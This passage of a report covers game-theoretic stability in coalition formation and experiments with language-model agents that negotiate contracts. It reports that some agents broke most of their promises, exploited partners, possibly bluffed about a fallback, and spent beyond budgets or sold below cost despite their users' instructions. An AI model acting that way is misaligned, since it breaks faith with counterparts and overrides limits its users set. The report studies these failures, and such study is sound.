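All three pairings are now stable, so the first pair to sign stays together. If that pair is agents 2 and 3, the total is 4, although 6 was possible. Agent 2 has reason to hurry, since it gets 2 from this partnership and nothing if agents 1 and 3 sign first.

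Larger groups can get stuck in arrangements that everyone dislikes. Suppose four agents form two pairs. All four would be happier if the pairs swapped partners, but none of them will accept a group of three. The swap takes two moves, and the first would create a group of three, so no agent makes that move.

A stricter condition lets whole groups move. Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024), in *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, study travellers who share vehicles with a limited number of seats and want to ride with their friends. A partition of the travellers is in the *contractual strict core* if any group that could break off, making some of its members better off and none worse off, would harm somebody outside the group. Suppose three friends have a car with two seats, and each values riding with a friend at 1. When two of them ride together, the third would gain by replacing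 either one, and the friend who stays in the pair would be no worse off. No arrangement is therefore stable without a veto, but if the friend who would be left behind can refuse the switch, the original pair is stable.

Levinger and colleagues prove that the contractual strict core is never empty in their games, and they show how to find a member of it quickly. Everyone starts alone, and two coalitions merge whenever they fit in one vehicle and the merger raises total utility. Each merger reduces the number of coalitions by one, so the process soon ends. No part of a coalition can then leave without harming someone, because friendships connect all its members and somebody would lose a friend.

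Without the veto, if friendships differ in strength, there may be no core stable partition even with three seats per vehicle, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. If all friendships count equally, a core stable partition always exists with three seats. Whether one always exists for larger vehicles is an open question, although a simple search with five seats found one in each of more than 100 million random networks.

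The quick method relies on friendships that both sides value equally. The firms don't meet this condition, since agent 1 values working with agent 2 at 4 and agent 2 values it at 1. But the contractual strict core is non-empty for any preferences, because it contains every Pareto efficient partition. A departure that helped somebody and hurt nobody would be a Pareto improvement, and an efficient partition has none. All three pairings are efficient, so all three are in the contractual strict core.

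A designer who thinks it is too strict to let any one partner veto a change could require only a majority's consent. Caulier, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2008), in *Contractually stable networks*, model agents who need their original partners' consent to any change, and find that the consent of a simple majority is enough to guarantee stability under certain rules for dividing the gains. This would change little in a pair, because there is only one partner to ask.

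### Side payments and the core

Suppose instead that agents are free to leave but can pay one another in a common unit, so a coalition can divide its total however it likes. Let v(C) be the total that coalition C can produce and xᵢ the amount agent i receives. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the *core* as the set of divisions in which, for every coalition C, the members' amounts xᵢ add up to at least v(C). No group can then leave and make all its members better off.

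All three firms lose money if they share vans. But they could sign an agreement under which only agents 1 and 3 share vans and the three of them divide the 6 points. For this division to be in the core, it must satisfy

- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 6
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4

Each agent appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 15. The agents need at least 7.5 points in total but have only 6. The core is therefore empty, so payments alone can't stabilise any partition.

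Instead, the agents outbid each other endlessly, and both parties to each new deal gain from it. Suppose agents 1 and 3 share their 6 points equally. Agent 2 offers agent 1 a partnership in which agent 1 gets 3.5 points and agent 2 gets 1.5. Agent 3, now alone, offers agent 2 an equal split of the 4 points they can earn together. Agent 1, now alone, then offers agent 3 an equal split of 6 points, which returns all three to where they began.

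Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general test in the 1960s. Give each coalition C a weight λ_C of at least zero, so that for every agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty exactly when every such set of weights satisfies

Σ λ_C v(C) ≤ v(N),

where N is the coalition of everybody. One direction is easy. If x is in the core, then each v(C) is at most the sum of its members' shares. Multiplying by the weights and adding up counts each agent's share exactly once, which gives the total v(N). The other direction follows from linear programming duality, which Bachrach and colleagues also use in their proofs.

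For the three firms, a weight of ½ on each pair gives ½ × (5 + 6 + 4) = 7.5. The weights can be read as working time, with each firm spending half its time with each partner. No timetable can achieve this, because whenever two firms work together, the third has no partner. Each firm can still threaten to leave with either partner, and the payoffs needed to keep all three from leaving add up to more than the group can produce.

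A coalition of all three worth 7.5 would hold together with side payments. Suppose working together gave every firm (2.5, 2.5), which each values at 2.5. Without payments, agents 1 and 3 would leave to get 3 each. If agent 2 pays agent 1 one point, the agents have 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each pair has exactly what it could get by leaving. No other division of the 7.5 would keep every pair from leaving.

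Payments can also destroy stability, because agents who want to leave can use them too. If agents 1, 2 and 3 together received (7.5, −3), they would value it at 3.3, 2.25 and 1.2. Without payments, no pair would leave, because at least one member of each pair would lose. With payments, the total of 6.75 is too small for any division to be stable. Agents 1 and 3, for example, have 4.5 between them and could share 6 by leaving.

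A rule that limits payments may therefore do better than free bargaining. Suppose the enforcer upholds only contracts that split a coalition's total equally. Each member then gets 2.5 points if agents 1 and 2 pair up, 3 if agents 1 and 3 do, and 2 if agents 2 and 3 do. Partners value their coalition equally, so the argument for agents with identical preferences applies. Agents 1 and 3 form the best pair and stay in it. Agent 2 would like to offer agent 1 more than half of their 5 points, but the enforcer would not uphold that contract.

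### Fair shares and stable shares

Agents that can't agree on a division may use a standard formula. The best known is the *Shapley value*, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. Agent 1 adds nothing if it joins first, 5 if it joins after agent 2 alone, 6 after agent 3 alone, and 2 if it joins last, since the other two could already produce 4. Its average over the six possible orders is 2.5.

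The *nucleolus* instead minimizes the largest gain any coalition could get by leaving, then the next largest, and so on.

| Rule and total | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Most a pair could gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapley value, 6 points** | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Nucleolus, 6 points** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Shapley value, 7.5 points** | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Nucleolus, 7.5 points** | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

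The Shapley value and the nucleolus always give a division, even when the core is empty. The Shapley value treats agents with equal contributions equally and gives nothing to an agent that adds nothing, but it can be unstable even when a stable division exists, as the third row shows. The nucleolus is always in the core unless the core is empty. In that case, it keeps the most that any group could gain by leaving as small as possible. With 6 points, its division would hold if a pair had to give up at least 1 point in total to leave.

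*On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) examines services in which users help distribute content from their own machines and receive a share of the savings. When costs are concave, the Shapley value is in the core if there is a single provider but never if there are two or more, so with multiple providers the coalition on which the payments depend doesn't form.

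### Subsidies and the cost of stability

An outside party, such as the owner of the system, could supply the 1.5 points the agents are short. Bachrach and colleagues consider a payment of this kind, made on condition that nobody leaves, and define the *cost of stability* as the smallest such payment that makes the core non-empty. Here it is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, and the agents end up with 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

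Agents 1 and 3 receive 6 between them, which is just what they produce. Agent 3 pays agent 1 half a point, and the whole subsidy goes to agent 2 for staying out. The owner could stabilise either of the other pairs in the same way, but at a higher price:

| Pair that works together | Their total | Subsidy to the third agent |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 3** | 6 | 1.5 |
| **1 and 2** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **2 and 3** | 4 | 3.5 |

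If the agents can't pay one another, it is enough for the owner to pay 1 point to agent 2 for staying alone. Agent 2 would also get 1 point with agent 1, so it has no reason to accept agent 1. If the agents can pay one another, agent 1 can offer agent 2 a better deal, so the owner has to pay more.

The subsidy costs the owner 1.5 points but gains the agents only 1, because it holds their total at 6, compared with an average of 5 over a full cycle of switching. The owner would therefore need a reason of its own to want stability, such as avoiding the cost of rerouting vans whenever the partners change.

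Larger groups can need a far higher subsidy. For example, seven agents could form seven committees of three, arranged so that each agent sits on three committees and any two committees share exactly one member. A coalition produces 1 point if it contains a whole committee and 0 otherwise. Every committee must receive at least 1 point to stay, and adding up the seven requirements counts each agent three times, so the agents need 7/3 points in total. Together they produce only 1 point, so the subsidy is 4/3, more than their entire output. Splitting up wouldn't produce more, since any two committees share a member and so can't work separately.

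Bachrach and colleagues build their worst cases from larger versions of this arrangement. They assume that merging two coalitions never lowers their total value and that no coalition has a negative value. The subsidy needed for n agents is then at most √n − 1 times their combined output, and in some games it is close to that limit. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times their output. If a coalition's value depends only on its size, the subsidy never needs to exceed the output.

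The owner must also know what every coalition could produce. Calculating the smallest sufficient subsidy means solving a linear program with one constraint for each coalition, so 30 agents give more than a billion constraints. For voting games in which agents have different weights, Bachrach and colleagues show that checking whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also give an efficient way to approximate the smallest sufficient subsidy as closely as the owner likes.

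### Buying a partner's consent

The agents don't need the owner's money if they combine payments with the veto, so that an agent may leave only with its partner's consent, but that consent can be bought. If agents 2 and 3 have signed, agent 1 can pay 2 points to agent 2 to release agent 3. The three agents then have 1, 2 and 3 points instead of 0, 2 and 2. If agents 1 and 2 have signed, agent 3 can pay each of them 1 point so that agent 1 joins agent 3 instead. The three agents then have 4, 1 and 1 points instead of 4, 1 and 0.

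Either way, agents 1 and 3 end up working together and the total is 6. They then stay together, because the gains from a further move could cover the losses only if the move raised the total, and 6 is the maximum. The same reasoning applies to any number of agents. *Coalitional games and contracts based on individual deviations* (2011) compares several such arrangements, including contractual and compensational stability, in games where agents choose both their partners and how to divide the proceeds.

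The weakness is that who gets paid depends on which contract is signed first. Agent 2 ends up with 2 points if it first signs with agent 3, 1 if it first signs with agent 1, and none if the other two sign first. It may therefore sign a contract it doesn't intend to carry out, just so it can charge for a release. This is another form of hold-up, and limiting that charge would reduce it.

### Payments set by a system owner

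So far, we have assumed that everyone knows what each partnership is worth to each agent. If only the agents know, the owner has to ask them, and needs mechanism design to give them a reason to answer honestly.

The standard payment rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, charges each agent for the loss that its report causes the others. With honest reports, the owner pairs agents 1 and 3. Without agent 1's report, the owner would have paired agents 2 and 3, giving them a total of 4 points instead of 3, so agent 1 pays 1. Without agent 3's report, agents 1 and 2 would have had a total of 5 points instead of 3, so agent 3 pays 2. Agent 2 pays nothing because its report doesn't change the owner's choice.

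Lying doesn't help an agent. If agent 2 claims that working with agent 1 is worth 3 to it, the owner pairs them. That leaves agents 1 and 3 with 4 points instead of 6, so agent 2 pays 2 for a partnership worth only 1 to it. In general, the charges make each agent's net result rise and fall with the true total, so each agent wants the owner to have accurate figures.

But honest reports don't make a coalition stable. After paying, agent 1 has 2 points and agent 3 has 1, but each would get 3 by pairing up without the owner. The rule works only if the owner controls who can form a partnership. The owner also keeps the 3 points it collects, since handing them back could give the agents a new reason to lie.

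With several objectives, the owner also has to decide how to weigh them. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a government that puts road maintenance out to tender and cares about both cost and traffic delays. Suppose three contractors bid:

| Contractor | Cost | Hours of delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 8 |
| **B** | 14 | 3 |
| **C** | 17 | 4 |

If the government values an hour of delay at 1, the bids from A, B and C have total costs of 18, 17 and 21, so B wins. The government pays B 15, the highest cost it could have bid and still tied with A. B has no reason to exaggerate its costs, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. The same method works for any other value of delay. A wins if an hour is valued below 0.8, B wins if it is valued above 0.8, and C never wins.

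For every weighting, there is a mechanism under which contractors gain nothing by misreporting their costs. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore suggest computing the best plan for each weighting, which gives a convex coverage set, and letting the government choose a weighting afterwards. Officials then don't have to put a price on delay before they know what avoiding it would cost. But each mechanism's guarantee applies to a weighting fixed in advance. If officials choose the weighting after seeing plans based on the bids, a contractor may be able to influence their choice by misreporting its costs.

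Threshold preferences can be simpler to handle. Suppose the government wants the cheapest bid with at most five hours of delay. It can discard A, give the job to B and pay B 17, the cost of the next eligible bid. Only one objective is left to compare, so an ordinary auction works. But the government has to set the right limit. If eight hours would have been acceptable, A would have won and received 14, so setting the limit at five costs the government an extra 3.

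The agents' reports must also be exact. Suppose agent 3 is unsure what working with agent 1 is worth and reports 1.5 instead of 3. The owner then sees a total of 4.5 for that pair and pairs agents 1 and 2, so agent 3 gets nothing and the total falls to 5. Asking each agent only which partner it prefers wouldn't be enough, because the three answers form a circle and don't show which pair has the highest total. When payoff vectors are public and only the preferences are private, the owner might learn enough by asking well-chosen questions, but in 2019 Rădulescu and colleagues knew of no research on whether an honest mechanism could work that way.

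### When utilities have no common unit

Most of these calculations add up different users' utilities, and the sums are meaningless if one user's points have no fixed exchange rate with another's. Multiplying all of agent 2's values by ten changes none of its choices, but the pairs are then worth 14, 6 and 22 instead of 5, 6 and 4, and the best pair becomes agents 2 and 3. The requirement of 7.5 points, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges also change.

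Consent to leave still works without a common unit, because it uses only each agent's own ranking. Its apparent disadvantage also disappears, because we can't say that a total of 4 is worse than a total of 6. We can say only that each pairing leaves a different agent with nothing.

Users with linear utilities can often find a common unit for side payments. Here the firms care about money saved, and they can pay each other money. Agent 1 gives money a weight of 0.6, so it would accept 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 units of money in place of one point. With everyone's values converted this way, the pairs are worth about 8.7, 12.5 and 9 units of money, in the order of the first table. Stability would take about 15.1 units, more than any pair is worth, so payments alone still fail. The cost of stability is about 2.6 units.

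This works because a linear user values each extra unit of money equally. A user with a threshold doesn't; for example, a payment matters to Carla only if it brings her back within her travel budget. The agents can still pay her, but they have to examine each deal separately because no single exchange rate describes the payment's effect.

Subsidies can still work in a limited form. If the agents can't pay one another, the owner can give agent 1 a bonus of 1.67 units of money for staying with agent 3. Agent 1 then values that partnership at 4, the same as working with agent 2, and has no reason to leave. The owner needs to know how much money agent 1 would accept, but doesn't have to compare agent 1's welfare with anyone else's.

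### Preferences that make remedies unnecessary

Some preferences guarantee a stable partition without vetoes or payments. Pápai (2013), in *Individual Preference Restrictions in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, looks for conditions that each agent can meet regardless of the others' preferences. Her main condition is that, for any two coalitions an agent prefers to being alone, the agent ranks their intersection (the members they share) at least as high as one of the two.

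Pápai proves that a core stable partition always exists if every agent meets this condition and no agent is indifferent between coalitions. The proof begins with coalitions that no smaller group of their own members would want to leave. If some members of such a coalition S would rather join outsiders in a coalition T, the condition implies that they also prefer the intersection of S and T to S. They would then want to leave S by themselves, which contradicts the choice of S. She also proves a converse, that any condition of this type that guarantees stability and allows a wide enough range of preferences must imply hers.

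All three firms violate the condition. Agent 1 likes working with agent 2 and with agent 3, but those two pairs have only agent 1 in common, and it likes being alone less than either pair. An agent that meets the condition can accept at most one partner in a pair. Agent 1 could still accept both the pair with agent 2 and the coalition of all three, because the pair is part of the larger coalition. The theorem assumes at least four agents, but adding a fourth firm that nobody wants to work with would meet that requirement without changing the example.

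With such a condition, agents can come and go without breaking the guarantee, as long as newcomers meet the condition too. An owner could also impose the condition by accepting only reports that satisfy it, although Pápai doesn't study how agents would respond. If each firm may name only one partner and names its favourite, agent 1 names agent 2, agent 2 names agent 3, and agent 3 names agent 1. No two firms name each other, so all three stay alone with 0 points. That outcome is stable according to the reports, but any two of the firms would still rather work together.

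## Experiments with language-model agents that negotiate and sign contracts

Most of the results so far concern agents that always act on their users' preferences. Many agents now run on large language models, which take instructions and can bargain in ordinary language, but also make mistakes a rational agent wouldn't. Researchers have begun to test whether such agents keep promises, write useful contracts and form stable partnerships.

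### Promises that agents can break

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game for two agents, Red and Blue. Both start in one corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. Stepping onto a square uses up one chip of that square's colour. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal corners are green. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue chips, and each has two green ones, so a player needs the other's help to cross squares of the other's colour. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise scores nothing.

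The game has 80 boards of three types:

- *Independent* (20 boards). Each player can finish with its own chips.
- *Mutually dependent* (20 boards). Neither can finish alone, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- *Asymmetric* (40 boards). Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for one of their partner's later moves, but they can't hand over chips in advance. They are free to break the promise. Suppose each player needs two chips from the other on a six-move route. If both keep their promises, each finishes with 10 chips and scores 70. If Blue pays for Red's two moves and Red then refuses to pay for Blue's, Red scores 80 and Blue scores 0.

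Six models each played against a copy of themselves. Their instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only if it raised their own score. The instructions also listed each player's best route, so that the game would test bargaining more than route-finding. The models broke 32% of their promises on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games. No game on the asymmetric boards ended with both players scoring higher than they could have without interacting.

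### Three kinds of contract

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. If they couldn't agree within eight turns, they played without one. The researchers tested three kinds:

- *Tile contracts* list the squares on which one player will pay for the other. A judge model turns the agreement into code, both players confirm it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
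- *Natural-language contracts* cover the same kind of deal, but the contract is simply the record of the negotiation. Before each move, the judge reads the record and decides whether the move falls under the agreement.
- *Points contracts* are side payments. Each player can commit to giving the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. The contract doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a move.

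This table gives the averages for the six models:

| | Both players finish | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both beat their solo score (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 60% | 77% | 0% |
| **Tile contract** | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| **Natural-language contract** | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| **Points contract** | 62% | 78% | 10% |

Tile contracts helped most, but only half of the models benefited much. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen-3-235B and from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B. For the other three models, it changed by at most 4 percentage points. Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract, so small differences mean little. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

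In another version of the game, players could exchange chips immediately, so neither had to trust the other to hand over chips later. In this version, tile contracts only raised the share of games that both players finished from 65% to 71%. This is consistent with enforcement helping mainly when one side has to deliver first.

The natural-language contracts did worst on the mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a tile contract. The players had agreed on about as many squares as under the tile contracts, around 2.6 per game, but they needed four between them and had to arrange the rest through promises during play. With a natural-language contract, they proposed fewer than half as many of these extra arrangements (1.4 per game instead of 3.0). When they declined to trade, they cited the contract in their written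 reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too heavily on contracts that didn't cover everything they needed. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its choice, but the fall in proposals also supports this conclusion.

The judge seems to have been accurate, at least when it approved moves. Of the 1,155 moves it approved as part of a contract, only three were mistakes, and in each case it confused a square with a nearby one. But this check leaves out moves that the judge wrongly refused, which could leave a player stuck and so might account for some of the poor results.

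### Why the stronger side gained so little

On asymmetric boards, tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. This may be because Red gains only from an unequal deal. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, for a score of 70, and Blue needs one red chip. If each spends a chip on one of the other's moves, Red uses as many chips as it would alone and still scores 70. If Blue instead spends chips on two of Red's moves in return for one, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65, while Blue would have scored nothing alone.

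The models often missed such deals. In 49% of tile contracts on asymmetric boards, each player covered the same number of squares. A better deal would also have required Red to reroute across the squares Blue was paying for. The researchers suspect that the models failed to plan the contract and the route together.

A points contract makes it easier to see how much one player gives the other. Blue can keep its route and promise Red 10 points for finishing, which again gives scores of 75 and 65 if Red covers one of Blue's moves. Red sometimes demanded more. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, it first asked for 20 points and settled for 18, with nothing for Blue in return. The players still had to arrange the moves themselves, and they often failed to. Qwen-3-30B broke 86% of its promises even with points contracts.

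Red also had more bargaining power when the players could see each other's position, chips and best route. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, Red negotiated a net payment of 12.9 points with this information and 5.1 without it. Red always opened the negotiations, and under points contracts it secured about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage. Proposers also have an advantage in bargaining theory, but these models may have gained theirs in another way.

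The players could also be wrong about their fallback. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, Blue claimed it could finish alone by a longer route, which is impossible on such a board. Red didn't challenge the claim and added a green chip to its offer. It isn't clear whether Blue was bluffing or had misread the board.

None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may plan better. But the incentive to break a promise comes from the rules of the game, so better planning alone wouldn't remove it.

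### When different models meet

A model paired with a copy of itself has a partner with the same tendencies, so Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on the mutually dependent boards. They paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 in some games and with the much weaker Qwen-3-30B in others.

| Average scores | No contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 (first) and Qwen-3-30B** | 0 and 8 | 54 and 47 |
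| **Qwen-3-30B (first) and GPT-4.1** | 52 and 3 | 65 and 49 |
| **GPT-4.1 (first) and Haiku 4.5** | 70 and 61 | 60 and 60 |
| **Haiku 4.5 (first) and GPT-4.1** | 63 and 71 | 61 and 59 |

Without a contract, the weaker model, Qwen-3-30B, often used the stronger GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped cooperating. When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. A tile contract prevented this exploitation and raised both models' scores.

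In games between GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and GPT-4.1 kept 81 of 109, which helps explain why GPT-4.1 scored more. With tile contracts, the scores were almost equal, but the joint score fell from about 132 to about 120. Enforcement therefore made the results fairer here but less efficient. Each cell in the table averages only 20 games, so the drop in the joint score may be partly chance.

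### Contracts compared with other remedies

In CT-Bench, the alternative to a contract is a bare promise. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. They used four games in which players do better by acting selfishly but everyone gains if all cooperate:

- The *prisoner's dilemma*.
- A *public goods game* with three players.
- A *trust game*, in which one player can invest and the other can share the return or keep it.
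- The *traveller's dilemma*, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting each other.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They played in every possible combination and were told to maximise their own points. Without any remedy, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

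The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With *reputation*, players changed partners and could see each new partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. With *mediation*, a player could let a mediator act for it, following a public plan that depended on which other players had also done so. With *contracts*, players could agree on payments between them that depended on their actions. For both mediation and contracts, each player proposed a plan or contract, the players voted, and each then chose whether to accept the winning proposal.

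The table puts all four games on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| | All six models equally common | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
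| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that score best become more common, but no model learns. The near-perfect figures therefore mean that the models that do well under a mechanism cooperate with one another, and aren't evidence that a mechanism can improve a model that does badly under it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and also under repetition or the fuller version of reputation if play is likely enough to continue. The differences in the first column therefore come largely from how well the models found and used those equilibria. The theorem is weaker than Christoffersen and colleagues' because it doesn't rule out bad equilibria, such as one in which everyone rejects the contract and defects.

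Contracts had their clearest lead in the public goods game, where they captured about 88% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 47% for mediation and 33% for repetition. In the trust game, repetition did best, with an average payoff of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for contracts. The models also wrote good contracts less reliably for that game. Each model's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium between half and two-thirds of the time, except Claude's, which did so 83% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of all proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good contract was often enough.

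The researchers also tried the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but a lone stag hunter gets little. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, so the players only have to coordinate. The average payoff was 3.7 out of 5 without a mechanism, and it rose to 4.8 with repetition but only to 4.3 with contracts, the smallest improvement from any mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from contracts, perhaps because the extra steps confused them. A simpler remedy than contracts may work better when agents only need to choose between equilibria.

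Contracts also redistributed payoffs. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff with contracts was 0.85, below the 1.00 that everyone gets if all defect. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice. The 0.85 figure is very uncertain, with an error of 0.62 either way, because each combination ran only three times. But it suggests that a language model may sign a contract that leaves its user worse off than having no contract.

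### Do stronger models win at the expense of weaker ones?

When two agents bargain over a price, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronics and houses, in simulated negotiations. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o. More capable models generally got better prices in both roles. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models also did better than smaller ones.

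The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed so few deals that several others made more total profit.

Some agents also broke their users' limits. Buyers sometimes spent more than their budget and sellers sometimes sold below cost, although they had instructions to reject such deals. For a user with a strict budget, like Carla, this could matter more than a slightly worse price. Buyers with large budgets also conceded sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. A user might therefore get a better deal by understating the budget to their own agent.

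Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents bargaining on behalf of real people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then traded without consulting them. The company ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone and twice with a random mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

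For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12, and neither is likely to be due to chance. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. In the mixed runs, Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

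The users didn't seem to notice, and rated deals by both models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic treats this as a warning that people with weaker agents may lose out without knowing it. But a few dollars may also have mattered less to the participants than which items they got. The agents knew little about what their users wanted, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, so the results may not carry over to less friendly markets.

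*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, offers some contrary evidence. When the researchers tripled the profit margin that buyer and seller had to divide, the buyer's share stayed fairly stable with the most capable model but rose with two smaller ones. They conclude that a more capable model doesn't necessarily get the buyer more, because capable models tend to produce balanced deals. Together with GPT-4.1's losses to Qwen-3-30B, this suggests that an advantage in haggling over prices doesn't carry over to every kind of negotiation.

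Instructions can matter too. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times, over a tenancy, a job offer or the price of a chair. The tenancy and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them.

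Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, so they earned more points and created more value for both sides in negotiations over several issues. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points, while dominant agents claimed more. Friendliness mainly helped agents avoid ending up with nothing. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The competition's entrants had days to refine their instructions, while the employees only mentioned a preferred style in an interview.

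### Can language models find stable coalitions?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now old models. Each agent had scores for several skills, such as mathematics and logic. A coalition's value was its members' highest score in each skill, averaged over all skills, minus a coordination penalty that grew faster than the number of members. The members shared this value equally.

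Across 2,400 trials, the agents reached a Nash stable partition 41.8% of the time with ordinary instructions, 58.4% when asked to reason step by step, and 73.2% with a five-step procedure for comparing coalitions.

We can learn little about the van-sharing problem from these figures, because members with equal shares always agree on how good their coalition is. This agreement rules out the three firms' cycle, although a Nash stable partition may still not exist.

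Inconsistent choices also cause instability. GPT-4 chose almost at random when two coalitions differed in value by less than about 0.15, and some coalitions in the game differed by only 0.08. If a partition depends on six close decisions and an agent makes each one consistently 95% of the time, all six are consistent only about 74% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that consistency matters more for stability than perfect rationality. An agent that always makes the same mistake at least doesn't keep switching coalitions.

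A stable partition may also involve no cooperation. In the paper's example with three agents, the formula gives each agent between 0.30 and 0.34 alone but at most about 0.12 in a pair, and all three do best by staying apart. A high rate of stability is useful only if the agents can gain from working together.

### One score for each agent

CT-Bench and the games that Tewolde and colleagues used test whether contracts can overcome the temptation to defect. They don't test the failure in the (Im)balancing act, where two users value the same average result differently. A CT-Bench score combines reaching the goal with saving chips, and it is nonlinear because chips count only for a player that reaches the goal. However, both players use the same formula and apply it to each game separately. They therefore average their utilities, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

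The tenancy and job negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition come somewhat closer, since the two sides had different priorities across several issues. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a league that went further in one respect. Its agents negotiated a series of deals with different opponents, and their utility functions made the deals interdependent. Such an agent can't value each deal separately, just as Carla can't value a single taxi ride separately. But the league compared how well the agents negotiated, and a high score doesn't show that their joint behaviour was stable.

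A more direct test could use the games in this report. Two language-model agents could negotiate a contract and then play the (Im)balancing act for many rounds, with each user's utility applied to the average. The pro rata payment would be a useful test of whether they can avoid a contract that looks good but is flawed. Three other agents could negotiate over van-sharing, first with no rules on leaving and then with a partner's veto or side payments. Researchers would need to record both whether the agents stop switching and how many points they earn.
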